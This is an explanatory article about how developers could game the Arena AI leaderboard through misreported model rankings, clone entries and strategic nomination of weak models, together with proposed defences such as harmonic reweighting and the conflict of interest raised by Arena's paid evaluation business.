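When a developer's models differ, its ranking of them is useful information. Hays and colleagues proved that if developers report the true order, the correction never increases the largest error in the scores. In their simulations, the overall ranking was also more accurate than the present one, even when developers made moderate mistakes in ordering their own models.

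But developers may have a reason to lie about which of their models is stronger. Suppose a company has a proprietary model and an open-weight model, with true strengths of 1502 and 1500. It can't win the overall ranking but has a good chance of winning the open-weight one. If it ranks the models honestly and the proprietary model scores only 1490, the open-weight model can't score more than 1490, even if the votes alone would have given it 1508. The company can avoid that risk by ranking the open-weight model first.

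Honesty becomes approximately optimal once there are enough votes. But as Hays and colleagues acknowledge, the method is least needed then, because luck has little effect. If the site makes the correction separately within each ranking, honesty is the best strategy with any number of votes, as long as the developer enters each model only once and knows the models' true order. In the example, the proprietary model would no longer affect the open-weight ranking. The drawback is that two models might appear in opposite orders in the overall ranking and another ranking.

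A developer that doesn't know the order of its own models could use private testing to find out. Hays and colleagues consider this legitimate if the site discards the private votes when it calculates the public scores. They also describe a version that follows the developer's order only when the models' confidence intervals overlap, so that a developer's mistake can't override clear evidence from voters.

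None of this would stop a developer from entering clones one after another. The developer could wait for the first clone's score, then enter a second and rank it above the first, and continue until one got a lucky score. Each new clone would be at the top of the developer's list, so the earlier scores wouldn't limit it. Arena accepts new models all the time, so it would need extra rules about when developers could change their lists.

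### Helping a model by entering others

Strategic nomination raises a model's rank by adding other models that it beats especially often. The method exploits the fact that Arena's ranking resembles an order of average win rates. In this example, models A and B compete for first place, and somebody enters a second copy of model C:

| | Against each other | Against C | Against D | Average win rate | Average with a second copy of C |
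|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48% | 70% | 50% | 56% | 59.5% |
| Model B | 52% | 60% | 62% | 58% | 58.5% |

The copy is a weak model that both A and B beat, but A beats it more often, so A moves into first place. Reweighting the votes so that every pair of models counts equally doesn't prevent this, because it gives the copy's battles as much weight as any other model's.

Fleisig and colleagues tested this on the same 100,000 Arena votes they used to study strategic voting. For each of the 55 models, they looked for the model whose copies would raise its rank the most, and added up to ten copies. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth, although most models gained between one and seven. When they also added prompts that suited the model they were trying to raise, the largest gain was 45 places, and nine models rose by more than ten.

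These maximum gains are probably overestimates because, as with the prompts in rare languages, the researchers copied old results, including any lucky wins. The dataset averages only about 67 votes per pair of models, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Ten copies of an obscure model would also be easy to notice, and only Arena can add models to the ranking.

Large developers can also tilt a ranking unintentionally, though less severely, by releasing whole families of models. Removing one family from the data shifted other models by up to four places relative to each other. Random changes of the same size explained some of these shifts, but not all.

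Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a site could refuse to accept many similar models at once. They also tested a change to the formula, called harmonic reweighting, which gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The site first ranks the models by how many others they beat head to head. A win by the model in place *r* then has the weight

$$w = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

where β sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1. The researchers found that 0.75 gave the best balance between preventing large gains and preserving the original ranking. At that setting, a win by the first-placed model has a weight of 1 and a win by the tenth-placed model has a weight of 0.325.

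Harmonic reweighting cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to eight. But the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the method prevents the most extreme cases without making manipulation less useful in general. It also hurts honest competitors. If the first- and tenth-ranked models each won half of their battles against each other, the weights would give the leader a win rate of about 75%. Scores would no longer predict how often one model beats another, and a low-ranked model would get less credit for its wins.

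### Selling tests to the companies Arena ranks

Arena decides how many variants a developer may test, when a score stops being preliminary and which corrections to apply. It also earns money from the developers these decisions affect. In September 2025 LMArena introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses feedback from its community to analyse models for AI developers and other businesses.

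IT之家 put Arena's annualised revenue at $30 million in January 2026, when investors valued the company at $1.7 billion. By June, annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income isn't recurring and depends on how much customers use the service, so it could fall quickly if large customers ran fewer tests. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

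Arena argues that its product is neutrality. When LMArena announced that it was becoming a company, it wrote that AI companies wanted neutral and reliable evaluation to help them develop models faster. In its 2025 funding announcement, it promised that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust".

This argument works well for private reports. A developer choosing between ten variants wants to know which is best, and inflated scores for all ten wouldn't help it choose. But it would benefit from an inflated public score, so its interest in honesty is weaker there. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities the banks wanted to sell. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

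Arena has less freedom to favour its customers than a rating agency does, because its scores come from votes and it publishes its scoring code. Nobody has publicly shown that a paying customer received a better score. But Arena could favour customers without altering any votes, for example through its rules on style control, sampling or suspicious votes. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because they can't see the full voting record.

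The conflict may affect the rules more than individual scores. Arena's policy doesn't state whether developers pay for private tests. If they do, the limit Singh and colleagues recommended would directly reduce Arena's income. Its investors have interests in the ranking too. Lightspeed, which has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, led the October round. Arena could address part of the problem by showing beside each model's score whether the developer is a paying customer and how many variants it tested.
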